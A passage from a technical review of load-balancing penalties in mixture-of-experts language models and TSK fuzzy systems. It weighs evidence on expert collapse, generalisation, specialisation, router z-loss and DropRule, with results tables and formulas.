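Some recent neuro-fuzzy work instead penalises the contents of the rules. *KANFIS* (Yong, Pei and colleagues, 2026) uses one penalty to limit the number of features in each rule and another to keep the rules distinct. The system adds membership degrees instead of multiplying them. In a model of a power plant's output, the most important rules had only one to three conditions, such as "ambient temperature is high".

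These penalties address different problems from a uniformity penalty, because a short, distinct rule can hardly ever be active, and several nearly identical rules can have equal average activations. Yong and colleagues report 93.8% to 93.9% accuracy at detecting spam, compared with 88.3% for a more conventional fuzzy system. The two systems also differ in structure, so the gain cannot be credited to the penalties alone.

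## Does spreading activation improve generalisation?

Even use of the components is worth having only if it leads to better predictions. Cui and colleagues argue that it does, and that this is why uniform regularisation (UR) makes fuzzy classifiers more accurate on new data. With an unstated assumption about capacity added, their argument is:

1. Starved components receive too little training to be useful.
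2. The task needs the capacity that these components would add.
3. Using more components for each prediction averages out their individual errors, as an ensemble does.
4. Spreading activation therefore lowers the error on new data.

The starvation premise follows from the gradients, because a component's gradients shrink as its activation falls. The capacity and averaging premises depend on the task and the model, and they imply different effects on error. Error on new data is the training error plus the *generalisation gap*, the extra error on examples the model has not seen. Using idle components adds capacity, which should lower the training error but may widen the gap if data are scarce. Averaging should narrow the gap. Only a narrower gap is better generalisation in the strict sense, so both training and test error are needed to tell the two effects apart.

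### Uniform regularisation on twelve data sets

Cui and colleagues tested UR on 12 public classification data sets from the UCI repository. The sets have 846 to 19,020 samples, 8 to 41 features and 2 to 10 classes. They randomly split each set 30 times into 70% training and 30% test data. Every fuzzy system had 20 rules.

The table gives average test accuracy in per cent, with the largest gains from UR first. BN is batch normalisation of the inputs to the consequents. The least-squares system uses fuzzy clustering to set its antecedents and regularised least squares to fit its consequents, with no gradient descent.

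| Data set | Plain | UR | BN | BN and UR | Least squares |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Satellite | 48.9 | 89.3 | 80.0 | 89.4 | 88.6 |
| Image segmentation | 57.6 | 85.6 | 75.6 | 95.0 | 95.7 |
| Waveform | 67.8 | 83.6 | 80.0 | 82.3 | 86.5 |
| Steel | 58.6 | 72.5 | 71.1 | 73.5 | 65.3 |
| MAGIC | 73.5 | 85.7 | 78.6 | 83.9 | 83.2 |
| Abalone | 58.2 | 62.4 | 71.3 | 73.1 | 73.2 |
| Page-blocks | 93.8 | 95.2 | 94.2 | 95.8 | 95.0 |
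| Vehicle | 69.7 | 70.9 | 73.5 | 79.1 | 74.1 |
| DRD | 66.2 | 67.1 | 66.2 | 67.2 | 68.2 |
| Yeast | 56.7 | 57.2 | 57.7 | 57.3 | 58.5 |
| Biodeg | 85.2 | 85.4 | 85.3 | 86.1 | 83.8 |
| Clave | 82.2 | 81.9 | 84.3 | 81.9 | 76.9 |
| Average | 68.2 | 78.1 | 76.5 | 80.4 | 79.1 |

UR raised average accuracy by 9.9 points without batch normalisation and by 3.9 points with it. Accuracy rose on 11 of the 12 data sets without batch normalisation and on 10 with it. It fell on Clave in both cases, and slightly on Yeast with batch normalisation. Without batch normalisation, accuracy on Clave fell only from 82.2% to 81.9%, while balanced accuracy, which counts every class equally, rose from 58.8% to 63.7%.

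The gains were very uneven. Without batch normalisation, Satellite alone accounted for about a third of the total gain, and the top five data sets for 93%. UR added an average of 1.1 points on the other seven.

The five large gains all came on data sets where plain gradient descent had performed poorly, scoring 7 to 40 points below the least-squares system. On Satellite, a decision tree with at most seven levels reached 85.2%, so the task is not especially hard. On the five data sets where plain gradient descent beat least squares or came within about 2 points, UR changed accuracy by between −0.4 and +1.4 points.

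UR alone still scored 1 point lower than least squares on average, so it mainly repaired a training failure that least squares avoids. Combined with batch normalisation, it scored 1.3 points higher than least squares, a smaller gain than over plain training.

Batch normalisation fixed much of the same failure without penalising unequal use. Alone, it raised average accuracy by 8.3 points, and on Abalone it helped far more than UR did. Cui and colleagues found that it increased the gradients of antecedents and consequents on Satellite, which speeds up training. It also made the average activations somewhat more even, so part of its benefit may have come from reducing starvation.

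Cui and colleagues tested significance with Dunn's test, which compares several methods by rank, and corrected for multiple comparisons. UR with batch normalisation was significantly better than plain training and than batch normalisation alone on both ordinary and balanced accuracy, but not significantly better than UR alone. Its advantage over least squares was significant only for balanced accuracy. Repeated splits of the same 12 data sets provide little evidence about other data, and on the 14 data sets with up to 4,955 features discussed earlier, adding both techniques slightly lowered average accuracy.

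The paper does not report training error with and without UR. It plots training loss only to show the effect of batch normalisation, with UR on in both cases. UR's gain could therefore come partly from a narrower generalisation gap, but the least-squares results suggest it comes mainly from better fit, because the least-squares system generalised well with the same number of rules and the same penalty weight on large consequent parameters. Early stopping may also have hurt plain training. Trial runs that stopped after 40 epochs without improvement set the length of the final run, so a gate stuck on a plateau could have received too little training.

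### Language models with and without a penalty

In 2017, Shazeer and colleagues ran an ablation on their language model with 256 experts. Test perplexity was 39.8 without a balancing penalty and 35.6 or 35.7 with each of five combinations of penalty weights, even though some combinations balanced the loads better than others. Preventing collapse therefore improved perplexity substantially, but balancing the loads further did not improve it more.

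The size of the loss fits the capacity premise. The collapsed model's loads were about as concentrated as if 25 experts had shared the work equally. A balanced model with 32 experts and nearly the same computation per word had a perplexity of 39.7. Five models that used similar computation, but used all their parameters on every word, had perplexities between 44.7 and 46.1. The collapsed model thus performed like a smaller mixture, and much better than the models without a mixture.

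In *OLMoE*, Muennighoff, Soldaini and colleagues (2024) also report training loss. They trained an open language model with and without a Switch-style penalty of weight 0.01. Within a few billion tokens, the model with the penalty had lower training loss, excluding the penalty, and lower validation loss. Without the penalty, the first mixture layer initially sent every token to one expert and later began to use a second, while the others remained almost idle.

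Balance therefore improved the fit. It is harder to say whether it also narrowed the generalisation gap, because a language model in pretraining mostly sees new text in each batch, so its training loss already approximates its performance on unseen data. Muennighoff and colleagues kept the penalty but warned that forcing roughly equal use of experts could prevent them from specialising.

Results from newer ablations are more mixed. *Mixture of Neuron Experts* (2025) tests an ordinary mixture with 925 million parameters, which uses 4 of 64 experts per token. Its average benchmark score was 44.66 without a balancing penalty and 45.02 with one. Individual scores changed much more, rising by 10.1 points on BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions, and falling by 9.9 points on WNLI, a small test of what pronouns refer to. Given these large changes in both directions, the average difference of 0.36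 points is weak evidence that the penalty helps.

In *Slicing and Dicing*, Li, Rothermel and colleagues (2026) trained more than 2,000 language models with up to 6.6 billion parameters. They set the penalty weight to 0.0001 or 0.01, with or without an extra bias that steers tokens towards underused experts. With up to 128 experts, no setting was clearly best. In the text, they report that the weakest setting, a weight of 0.0001 and no bias, was the worst at every scale, and they link this to greater imbalance. However, in the caption for models with 50 million active parameters, they identify the strongest combination as the exception instead. None of the four settings switches balancing off completely, so the comparison is more useful for tuning a penalty than for learning whether it prevents collapse.

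More even loads can also go with worse predictions. *A Theoretical Framework for Auxiliary-Loss-Free Load Balancing of Sparse Mixture-of-Experts* (2025) compares several balancing methods. The usual penalty produced the most even loads but the highest validation loss, while the method with the lowest validation loss left the loads most uneven. The penalty's gradients, rather than evenness itself, may be to blame. Teng and colleagues point out that when the penalty is strong, these gradients can harm the main task by conflicting with specialisation. The earlier results on batch scope fit this explanation, since perplexity improved when the penalty let experts be busy on some texts and idle on others.

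Some architectures may not need a penalty. In *Path-Constrained Mixture-of-Experts*, Gu, Likhomanenko and colleagues (2026) had each block of four consecutive layers share one gate. Without a penalty, their model kept expert use balanced and reached higher final accuracy on two benchmarks than it did with one. Removing the penalty from a model with a separate gate in every layer made training more erratic.

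### When the extra capacity is useful

Kiselev tested the capacity premise on small images of handwritten digits. The gate sent each image to one of two experts, and each expert had to compress 64 pixels into four hidden units before choosing among ten digits. Kiselev added a constant bias towards one expert. Over five random initialisations, a larger bias made the loads more uneven and lowered the average test accuracy. A squared penalty on average activation kept the loads closer to equal, and accuracy did not fall in the same way. At a fixed bias, stronger penalties generally restored accuracy, though not every increase in the penalty helped.

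This result depended on the experts being tiny. Kiselev notes that a sufficiently wide expert can solve the task alone, in which case collapse hardly affects accuracy. Kiselev describes the benefit of balancing as better generalisation, but reports accuracy only for test images. An expert with four hidden units would probably struggle to fit all the training digits too. The experiment also imposes the imbalance from outside, so it measures how collapse affects accuracy but not how often collapse would arise naturally.

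Idle components were also harmless in two earlier examples. Chen and colleagues' experiment on clustered data left four experts unused, and each task in Mod-Squad rarely used some of the experts.

Even where extra capacity is useful, the model needs enough data to train it. Li, Rothermel and colleagues found that language models kept improving with more experts, even when the expert layers had 128 times as many parameters in total as they used per token. But mixtures with 10 or 20 million active parameters failed to beat ordinary networks with the same number of active parameters. When the 10-million models were trained on 20 times as much text, and the 20-million models on 5 times as much, their results resembled those of the 50-million-parameter models, where mixtures often beat ordinary networks.

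Extra capacity can widen the generalisation gap. Shazeer and colleagues trained one large mixture-of-experts model to translate between several languages. It beat an ordinary multilingual network on 11 of 12 language pairs but scored 1.8 BLEU points lower from English to Korean. They attribute the lower score to severe overtraining on the rarer language pairs, whose few examples were repeated many times in the training data.

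### How much averaging can add

A simple calculation shows what the averaging premise requires. Suppose that on a given input, every component's error has mean zero and mean square $v$, and that any two errors have correlation $\rho$. The mean squared error of the mixture is then

$$v\left[\rho+(1-\rho)\sum_r p_r(x)^2\right].$$

With 20 equally weighted components, this is $0.05v$ if their errors are independent and $0.81v$ if their errors have a correlation of 0.8. In the second case, averaging removes less than a fifth of the error. Components that train together on the same data, or share most of a network, may well have highly correlated errors.

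The formula depends on the activations for one input, not on their averages over the data. Case A has perfectly even use but no averaging, so a uniformity penalty can succeed completely without providing the benefit Cui and colleagues describe.

The per-input entropies on Satellite suggest that UR brought more rules into each prediction. But UR also gave neglected rules more training, and the entropies cannot show which change raised the accuracy.

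Averaging can also increase error if one component is much worse than another. If two components have independent errors with mean squares of 1 and 10, weighting them equally gives a mean squared error of 2.75, which is worse than using the better component alone. Equal weights help only if the worse component's mean squared error is less than three times the better one's. Starved components will often exceed this limit, so spreading activation has to begin during training, when it can also improve them.

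In TSK systems, linear rules with equal weights on every input also combine into a single linear function. Training fits that function as a whole, rather than fitting separate predictions whose errors could cancel.

Li, Rothermel and colleagues tested the effect of using more components without adding capacity. They split the feed-forward blocks of ordinary language models into up to eight smaller parts and kept every part active. Performance fell as the parts became smaller, whether the parts were weighted equally or by a learned gate. Like experts in a language model, these parts feed later layers and do not make separate predictions.

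Gu and colleagues varied the number of active experts in a model with 16 experts per layer. Average accuracy on eight benchmarks was 50.0% with two active experts, but about 45.7% with either one or all sixteen. They suggest that a second expert adds useful corrections, while adding more weakens each expert's training signal and the pressure on it to specialise.

Even the gain from activating two experts instead of one may not come from averaging. Li, Rothermel and colleagues also found that models with one active expert did relatively badly. They suggest this is because each token updates the gate's parameters for only that expert, so the gate cannot adjust the experts' scores relative to each other.

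Rokah, Veress and colleagues (2026), in *Mixture-of-Experts Models in Vision*, provide a rare comparison that separates fit from generalisation. They trained three versions of an image classifier on CIFAR-10, which has ten classes, each with a different final module of similar size. All three reached 100% training accuracy, so the differences in validation accuracy reflect generalisation. Validation accuracy was 87.86% with an ordinary module, 88.24% with a mixture that used all eight experts, and 88.16% with one that used two of eight.

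Using four times as many experts per image made a difference of 0.08 points. The formula would predict this if the experts' errors were highly correlated, and all the experts did receive the same features from a shared network. Rokah and colleagues tested no mixture without a balancing penalty, so the experiment cannot show whether balance itself improved generalisation.

### Overused experts and adversarial robustness

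One result from Pavlitska and colleagues seems to favour concentration. They repeated their fixed-expert test on the adversarially trained image classifiers, measuring robustness as accuracy on perturbed test images. Under the Switch loss, which balanced expert use less than their other penalty, some experts were more robust alone than the whole mixture in three of five layer sizes. These experts' accuracy was about 25% in layers with 4 and 16 experts and about 22% in layers with 32, up to 7.5 points higher than an ordinary network's.

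Pavlitska and colleagues suggest that overused experts became robust because adversarial training concentrated on them. This is plausible, but their results do not establish it. They plot expert use for layers with eight experts, whereas the robust experts appeared in layers with 4, 16 and 32. They also do not compare each expert's robustness with its share of the training inputs.

The explanation also has a problem, because a mixture that sends nearly all inputs to one robust expert should be nearly as robust as that expert. Part of the advantage may instead come from removing the gate. A perturbation can cause a mixture to err by sending an image to the wrong expert, which cannot happen when the expert is fixed.

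Complete models did better when expert use was balanced. The entropy loss made them more robust than the Switch loss did in nearly all configurations. Using two experts per image instead of one also helped consistently, but using more than two added little.

Balancing helped less with accuracy on unperturbed images. In adversarially trained models, this accuracy fell steadily as the number of experts grew under the entropy loss, but rose slightly up to eight experts under the Switch loss. Robustness declined beyond eight experts with both losses, possibly because each expert received too few images. Spreading a fixed amount of data more widely can leave many experts undertrained instead of a few. CIFAR-100 has 50,000 training images, so 32 equally used experts would see only about 1,560 each per epoch if each image went to one expert.

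### Conditions for the argument to hold

The case for spreading activation is strongest when the components in use are too small for the task and there is enough data to train the rest. The unused components must also become more active early enough in training to learn. The main benefit is then better fit, as in Shazeer and colleagues' language model and probably in most of UR's large gains.

The penalty should leave the gate free to send different inputs to different components. Once every component receives enough inputs to learn from, spreading activation more evenly is unlikely to help, and a stronger penalty may interfere with specialisation.

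Averaging helps only if several components are active on the same input and their errors are similar in size but not closely correlated. There is little evidence of such a benefit, especially in fuzzy systems. A direct test would be to train the same TSK classifiers with and without UR, report both training and test error, and then repeat the predictions using only the most active rule on each input. If accuracy hardly changed, averaging would have contributed little.

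## What equal use does not secure

A uniformity penalty is smallest when every component has an equal share of the inputs, so four identical components satisfy it as well as four specialists. The penalty can even make components more alike by moving inputs away from the components that suit them.

### How a push for balance can blur the components

Suppose 70% of inputs have a target of 1 and the other 30% a target of −1, and each of two components outputs a constant. The best gate sends the common inputs to the first component and the rare ones to the second, and squared-error training brings their outputs to 1 and −1. A penalty that equalises use has to move 20% of all inputs from the first component to the second. The second component then trains on two common inputs for every three rare ones, so its output settles at −0.2 instead of −1.

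This also weakens the gate's training signal. With two components, the earlier formula for the task gradient becomes

$$\frac{\partial L}{\partial s_1}=p_1p_2\,g\,(y_1-y_2),$$

which is proportional to the difference between the outputs. That difference has fallen from 2 to 1.2, so the gradient is 40% weaker for the same activations and the same slope $g$. The penalty's gradient does not depend on the outputs, so it keeps its full strength. If the components become identical, the task gradient vanishes and only the penalty moves the gate.

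More components would remove the conflict in this example. With ten, seven could handle one kind of input and three the other, so that each component gets an equal share and none handles both kinds. The conflict is therefore worst when there are few components and the data is skewed, or when the penalty averages over a small batch of similar inputs.

In a fuzzy system, the rules could also become harder to interpret. If cold, windy days were rare in the heating example, uniform regularisation would widen the "cold, windy" rule or move its centre until it also covered much of the mild weather. Its consequent would then fit a mixture of conditions, and "cold, windy" would no longer describe the rule well. However, the experiments on this conflict all use neural networks.

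### Adding losses that separate the experts

*Advancing Expert Specialization for Better MoE* (Guo, Lu and colleagues, 2025) describes the conflict as a loop. Under top-k routing, the penalty can cause an expert to be selected for a token that does not suit it. The expert's weight on that token rises from zero, and the expert starts to learn from it. As more experts learn from similar tokens, their outputs converge and the gate has less basis for distinguishing them. The gate's weights become more uniform and its selections more random, which sends more tokens to the wrong experts.

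Their remedy keeps the balancing penalty and adds two terms. An orthogonality loss reduces the projections of the selected experts' outputs onto one another, so that experts working on the same token produce outputs in different directions. A variance loss rewards each expert's activation for changing from token to token:

$$L_v=-\frac1R\sum_{n=1}^{N}\sum_{r=1}^{R}\left(p_r(x_n)-\bar p_r\right)^2=-\frac NR\left[\frac1N\sum_{n,r}p_r(x_n)^2-\sum_r\bar p_r^2\right].$$

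The first sum in the bracket favours a decisive gate, and the second favours equal use. The variance loss is thus a squared counterpart of the mutual-information penalty. Like that penalty, it has zero gradient when every token gets the same activations.

Guo and colleagues fine-tuned three language models with about 16 billion parameters each and tested them on 11 benchmarks. Their method scored highest in 29 of the 33 comparisons with four other training methods. Its average score across the benchmarks was 4.4 to 8.1 points above that of an ordinary balancing loss, and 3.1 to 4.3 points above that of the best alternative for each model. Adding the two losses left the balance of the loads almost unchanged. But all the models were weak after fine-tuning. On MMLU, a four-choice test of general knowledge where guessing gives 25%, every score was between 27% and 41%.

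These results support the added losses more strongly than the loop. Guo and colleagues conclude that the balancing penalty alone makes experts overlap more than no penalty does, but the figures in their text suggest the opposite. With the penalty, the silhouette coefficient, which measures how clearly clusters separate, was more than 0.05 higher, and the variance of the gate's weights was 0.0045 higher. They also found that removing the penalty improved benchmark results, which fits their account. But the experts had already formed during pretraining, so this does not show that a model trained from scratch would do better without balancing.

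### What stronger balancing costs

Hou and Yurtsever (2026), in *Rethinking MoE Load Balancing as Feedback Control*, measured the trade-off more directly. They continued training OLMoE, which has 64 experts per layer, on computer code, using different weights on a Switch-style penalty. The table gives the results after 16,500 steps. Lower is better for MaxVio and perplexity.

| Penalty weight | MaxVio | Perplexity, code | Perplexity, mixed text | MMLU |
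|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 5.83 | 2.19 | 7.23 | 50% |
| 0.01 | 4.43 | 2.19 | 7.21 | 49% |
| 0.08 | 2.30 | 2.22 | 7.32 | 46% |
| 0.4 | 0.95 | 2.25 | 7.60 | 46% |
| 0.8 | 0.60 | 2.27 | 7.77 | 42% |
| 4 | 0.23 | 2.29 | 8.38 | 41% |

Each increase in the penalty's weight made the loads more even and the predictions worse. Hou and Yurtsever also calculated the mutual information between a text's domain and the experts it used. With seven equally sampled domains, the maximum is $\ln 7$, or 1.95. After training on code, the mutual information was 0.137 without a penalty and 0.110 with a weight of 0.01, and larger weights lowered it further. Collapse cannot explain the fall, because the entropy of the experts' average use stayed within 3% of its maximum.

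Training on a single domain makes the conflict especially severe, as in the earlier case of a micro-batch of only code. On a mixed corpus, the same weight of 0.01 lowered the mutual information only from 0.146 to 0.135.

Losing domain information is also not always harmful. At a penalty weight of 0.01, a fifth of the domain information was gone after training on code, but perplexity hardly changed. The damage at larger weights may come partly from the penalty's gradient conflicting directly with the task gradient, whether or not the experts became more alike.

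### Grouping inputs by their gradients

Li, Du and colleagues, whose simplified model of winner-take-all training appeared earlier, propose *gradient-aligned routing*, a more direct way to divide work among experts. It sends two examples to the same expert if they would change its parameters in similar directions.

For each group $m$ of up to eight examples from one task, Li, Du and colleagues compute a gradient vector $g_m$ by adding up the corresponding entries of all the experts' gradients. With $p_{mr}$ for the group's average activation on expert $r$, the extra loss is

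$$L_{\text{align}}=-\sum_{r=1}^{R}\frac{\left\lVert\sum_m p_{mr}\,g_m\right\rVert^2}{\sum_m p_{mr}+\epsilon}.$$

The constant $\epsilon$ prevents division by zero. In the numerator, gradients that point the same way add up and opposing ones cancel. The denominator stops an expert from scoring highly just because it handles many examples. If all the gradients were identical and $\epsilon$ were zero, every way of dividing the examples among the experts would score the same, so the loss does not reward equal use in itself.

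Suppose three gradients of length 1 are to be divided between two experts. The inner product is 0.9 for the first two gradients and 0.2 for each of the other pairs. Grouping the first two gives a total reward of 2.9, while pairing either of them with the third gives 2.2. The loss is therefore lower for the first grouping, even though no two gradients conflict. This loss trains only the gate, and the rest of the model learns from the task loss as usual.

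Li, Du and colleagues tested gradient-aligned routing on five mixtures of text-classification tasks, with five to eight tasks in each. The models had eight experts and used four per input. With a fully trainable RoBERTa language model, the method raised average accuracy by 1.07 percentage points over training on the task loss alone (95% confidence interval 0.70 to 1.43). When two other language models were frozen and only small added modules were trained, the gain was 1.10 points (0.66 to 1.53).

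The frozen models also allow a comparison with balancing losses. *Gradient purity* is the share of an expert's gradient, measured by length, that comes from its main task. The next-to-last column shows the number of experts whose load is at least half an equal share.

| Method | Accuracy | Load variance | Experts in regular use | Gradient purity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Task loss only | 75.9% | 0.031 | 52% | 0.437 |
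| Load-balancing loss | 75.6% | 0.010 | 73% | 0.443 |
| Switch-style loss | 75.7% | 0.008 | 75% | 0.442 |
| Gradient-conflict loss | 74.4% | 0.001 | 97% | 0.420 |
| Gradient-aligned routing | 77.0% | 0.015 | 62% | 0.565 |

The two balancing losses cut the load variance by more than two-thirds but left purity, the measure of specialisation, almost unchanged. This supports the claim that balance does not produce specialisation, but not the stronger claim that it destroys it. The gradient-conflict loss, which discourages sending an input to an expert whose other inputs produce opposing gradients, gave the most even loads in the table and the lowest accuracy.

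Purity does not reliably predict accuracy either. With the trainable RoBERTa model, a method that adjusts conflicting task gradients had higher purity than gradient-aligned routing but was 1.84 points less accurate. Gradient-aligned routing also benefits from task labels, because each group contains examples from only one task, and these labels may be harder to obtain in general pretraining. All the tests involved fine-tuning on English classification.

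### Redundancy and the router z-loss

Two self-published research posts describe similar problems in much larger models, based on the researchers' own training runs. In the July 2026 post, Li, Jin and colleagues distinguish ordinary collapse from "under-specialization", in which every expert receives its fair share of tokens, so MaxVio stays near zero, but several experts respond to much the same tokens. The outputs of these overlapping experts then add little to those of the shared expert or to the signal that bypasses the layer.

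Li, Jin and colleagues look for redundant experts by measuring the gap between the highest score and the lowest selected score on each token. In a model with 512 experts and 8 active per token, a small gap means that the gate scores the chosen experts almost equally and could easily have picked others. They suggest that the scores are close in early layers because the token vectors there are not yet varied enough to guide the gate. But near-equal scores show only that the gate barely distinguishes between the experts. Establishing that the experts are redundant would require swapping them and checking whether the predictions change.

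The post also challenges a common use of the *router z-loss*, which limits the size of the gate's scores:

$$L_z=\zeta\,(\ln Z)^2,\qquad Z=\sum_{j=1}^{R}e^{s_j}.$$

Here $\zeta$ is the penalty's weight, and training averages the loss over tokens. Marin's *ZLoss vs Not 1.4B* gives the same formula for the softmax that predicts the next token. The router version began as protection against numerical errors, but people often treat it as a load-balancing tool.

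The z-loss formula does not reward balance. With scores of 2, 1, 0 and −1, $\ln Z$ is 2.44 and the loss is $5.95\zeta$. Lowering every score by 2.44 brings the loss to zero without changing any activation. Li, Jin and colleagues found that, at large weights, the z-loss caused the last-layer collapse mentioned earlier but reduced under-specialisation in the first layers.

Its gradient for score $j$, $2\zeta p_j\ln Z$, suggests one way the effect could vary between layers. When $\ln Z$ is positive, gradient descent lowers the leading component's score the most, which favours balance. When $\ln Z$ is negative, gradient descent raises that score the most, which favours concentration. This may have contributed to the last-layer collapse, but the formula alone does not show that it did.

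### Whether balancing separates the gate from its experts

The z-loss also complicates a finding by Ahrac, Hochwald and Geva in *Routers Learn the Geometry of Their Experts*. Under the task loss, the same tokens update an expert's input weights and its row of the gate's parameters. With a Switch-style penalty, every token can also change the rows of experts it is not routed to.

To measure the effect, Ahrac and colleagues trained two billion-parameter models on about 50 billion tokens. In the three layers they examined, the average cosine similarity between rows was 0.57 to 0.63 in the model with the penalty. It was 0.13 to 0.32 in the other model, which balanced loads by adjusting a bias for each expert. They conclude that the penalty makes the experts' rows more alike and leaves the gate less information for choosing between them.

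But the model with the penalty also had a z-loss, which is a more likely cause of the similarity. On any token, the balancing penalty's score gradients sum to zero across experts, so plain gradient descent on the penalty moves some rows towards the token's vector and others away, leaving the average row unchanged. The z-loss moves every row in the same direction. The Adam optimiser rescales individual gradients, so in practice the balancing penalty's effects may not cancel exactly, but nothing in the penalty itself pushes all the rows the same way.

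A component shared by all the rows is also harmless by itself, because it adds the same amount to every score and the softmax cancels it. The perplexities on training text are consistent with this, at 15.09 with the penalty and z-loss and 15.01 with the biases.

These losses also do not prevent the gate and experts from matching. OLMoE used both in training, yet Ahrac and colleagues found that its experts respond more strongly to tokens for which the gate gives them higher scores. They also removed the direction of the gate's row from the selected experts' inputs, one layer at a time, while keeping the selection fixed. In 15 of 16 layers, this raised the loss by 1.6 to 54 times the median increase from removing comparable directions.

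### Whole layers of experts that fade

The August 2026 post by Jin, Li and colleagues describes a more complete failure despite healthy load figures. Their main model has about 60 billion parameters and 31 mixture layers. Each mixture layer has one shared expert and 768 routed experts, 8 of which process each token. In the lower layers, the routed experts' weights grew at first and then shrank, in some cases to less than a tenth of their initial size. Training and validation loss kept falling normally, and the load measures eventually looked healthy.

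When Jin and colleagues masked all the routed experts in an affected layer, the model's quality hardly changed, because it depended on the shared expert and the other layers. The routed experts in such a layer lose influence together, so this is not winner-take-all collapse among them. A uniformity penalty cannot detect the problem, since loads and activations do not depend on the size of the experts' outputs.

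The experts shrink because of how AdamW handles very small gradients. It divides each parameter's step by the recent size of that parameter's gradients plus a constant, usually $10^{-8}$, and separately shrinks the parameter a little at every update. If the gradients are around $10^{-10}$, the constant reduces the step to about 1% of its normal size, but the shrinkage continues at full strength.

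Either lowering the constant to $10^{-12}$ or switching to the Muon optimiser kept the weights from shrinking. But results on downstream tasks did not improve correspondingly, and the rest of the model still made little use of the experts.

Jin and colleagues trace the problem to the first few thousand steps of training. If later layers learn to ignore a lower layer's output during that time, the lower layer's learning signal fades and recovery becomes difficult. They therefore add a temporary loss for predicting the next token directly from the first mixture layer's output. The later layers cannot reduce this loss, so the first layer has to learn something useful, and the later layers can start to use its output.

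In a model with 180 billion parameters, the researchers applied the temporary loss for only 4,000 of 135,000 steps. It prevented the shrinkage and improved both validation loss and load balance. Scores rose by 2.8 points on MMLU and 4.8 on MMLU-Pro, a harder version of the test. This is a large benefit from 3% of the training steps, but it comes from only one experiment at that scale. The researchers also made their 60-billion-parameter design unusually sparse, narrow and deep to expose the failure, so more conventional models may suffer less from it. However, they report collapsed layers in three open models, MiMo-v2.5-pro, Qwen3.5 and Qwen3.8-Max.

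Experts do not always keep a role they learn early in training. Ticinovic and Han (2026), in *Expert Collapse and Compositional Failure in Simple Multimodal MoE*, first trained a vision expert and a text expert on separate data, and the experts specialised by object. Ordinary training on both kinds of data then overwrote this specialisation, leaving representations that grouped inputs only by whether they were images or text. The effect of the temporary loss may have lasted because later layers came to depend on what the early layer had learned.

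### Penalties for difference

Other researchers add a loss that acts on the experts themselves. Lv, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Coupling Experts and Routers in Mixture-of-Experts via an Auxiliary Loss*, use the gate's row for each expert as a stand-in for the tokens it receives. They add a little noise to each row, feed it to every expert and measure the length of the resulting internal activation. With $M_{ij}$ for the response of expert $j$ to the stand-in for expert $i$, the *expert-router coupling loss* is

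$$L_{\text{ERC}}=\frac1{R^2}\sum_i\sum_{j\neq i}\Big[\max(M_{ij}-aM_{ii},0)+\max(M_{ji}-aM_{ii},0)\Big].$$

With $a=1$, the loss is zero when each expert responds at least as strongly to its own stand-in as to any other, and no other expert responds more strongly to that stand-in. A smaller $a$ requires a wider gap between these responses, and therefore more specialisation. Computing the loss takes only $R^2$ responses, however many tokens are in the batch, and slowed training by less than 1%.

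In a model with 15 billion parameters and 256 experts, the coupling loss raised scores on all eight benchmarks that Lv and colleagues report, by an average of 1.3 points. They kept a Switch-style penalty throughout. In a smaller model with 64 experts, adding the coupling loss hardly changed the balancing loss, so equal use and a better match between gate and experts are compatible.

In that smaller model, specialisation could also go too far. Every value of $a$ from 0.4 to 1 beat ordinary training, but the mildest setting, 1, was best. With 256 experts, the best value was 0.5. Lv and colleagues suggest that every input needs a useful set of eight experts, which is harder to assemble from a small pool of narrow specialists.

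They also report that the gate's rows in their ordinary model had an average absolute cosine similarity of only 0.15, despite the balancing penalty. This is further evidence that balancing alone need not make the rows alike. Because the similarity was already low, a loss that pushes the rows apart had little room to improve it, and such a loss brought only limited gains.

Penalising similarity between the experts' weights did no better. In *Geometric Regularization in MoEs*, Kim (2026) flattened each expert's weight matrix into a vector, scaled it to length 1 and penalised the squared inner products between different experts' vectors. Kim tested this on a language model with about 130 million parameters, eight experts per layer and no balancing loss.

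| Penalty weight | Overlap of weights | Overlap of outputs |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.00054 | 0.572 |
| 0.001 | 0.00075 | 0.581 |
| 0.01 | 0.00116 | 0.577 |
| 0.1 | 0.00204 | 0.593 |
| 0.2 | 0.00278 | 0.564 |

The overlap of the weights increased, although the penalty should have reduced it. Kim reports a rise of up to 114%, which is the figure for a penalty weight of 0.01, but at 0.2 the overlap was about five times its original value. Kim suspects that the penalty interfered with ordinary training but does not test this. The overlap of the outputs hardly changed, and perplexity did not reliably improve on any of three data sets.

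Even a successful penalty of this kind would not guarantee different outputs. The matrices

$$W_1=\begin{pmatrix}1&0\\0&1\end{pmatrix},\qquad W_2=\begin{pmatrix}1&0\\0&-1\end{pmatrix}$$

have an inner product of zero when flattened, yet both leave the input (1, 0) unchanged. If most inputs lie near that direction, the two experts do the same work.

Guo and colleagues avoid this problem by acting on the experts' outputs. But Lv and colleagues object that orthogonal outputs are not the same as specialisation either, because outputs can have any length and orthogonal vectors are easy to find in a high-dimensional space. Two experts could produce orthogonal outputs on every token without either being better suited than the other to any token.

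A balancing loss can also encourage similar tokens to go to the same experts while still spreading the load. Omi, Sen and Farhadi (2025) use such a loss in *Load Balancing Mixture of Experts with Similarity Preserving Routers*. They report 36% faster convergence than with a popular balancing loss, and less redundancy between experts.

Overlap between experts does not prove that they are interchangeable. *Beyond Geometric Complementarity* (2026) examines six models in which the directions used by different experts overlap heavily, with differences between experts about as large as the variation within one. It compares each lower-ranked selected expert with alternatives that have similar loads, keeping the higher-ranked experts fixed. The selected expert fitted the tokens better in all 39 comparisons, though sometimes by very little.

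## Spreading activation without a penalty

In winner-take-all feedback, a component with a higher score receives more activation or more inputs, so it gets more training, and its better outputs raise its score again. Some methods interrupt one of these steps without changing the loss.

### Dropping rules at random

*Optimize TSK Fuzzy Systems for Regression Problems* (Wu, Yuan and colleagues, 2019) introduced DropRule. For each training example, DropRule keeps each rule with probability $P$ and otherwise sets the rule's firing level to zero. The system then normalises the remaining firing levels, computes its output and updates only the rules that were kept. After training, the system uses every rule.

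DropRule adapts dropout, which switches off random units of a neural network during training. In *MBGD-RDA Training and Rule Pruning for Concise TSK Fuzzy Regression Models*, Wu (2020) credits Khalifa and Frigui with an earlier version for fuzzy classifiers. They dropped rules after normalisation, so they had to rescale the output at test time. DropRule doesn't need this rescaling because the activations of the remaining rules always sum to 1.

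DropRule mainly weakens the link between activation and training. Suppose four rules have activations of 0.97, 0.01, 0.01 and 0.01 on every input, and $P=0.5$. When the first rule is dropped, the remaining rules share all the weight. Averaged over the random draws, each weak rule's activation is about 0.15 instead of 0.01, so its consequent trains much faster.

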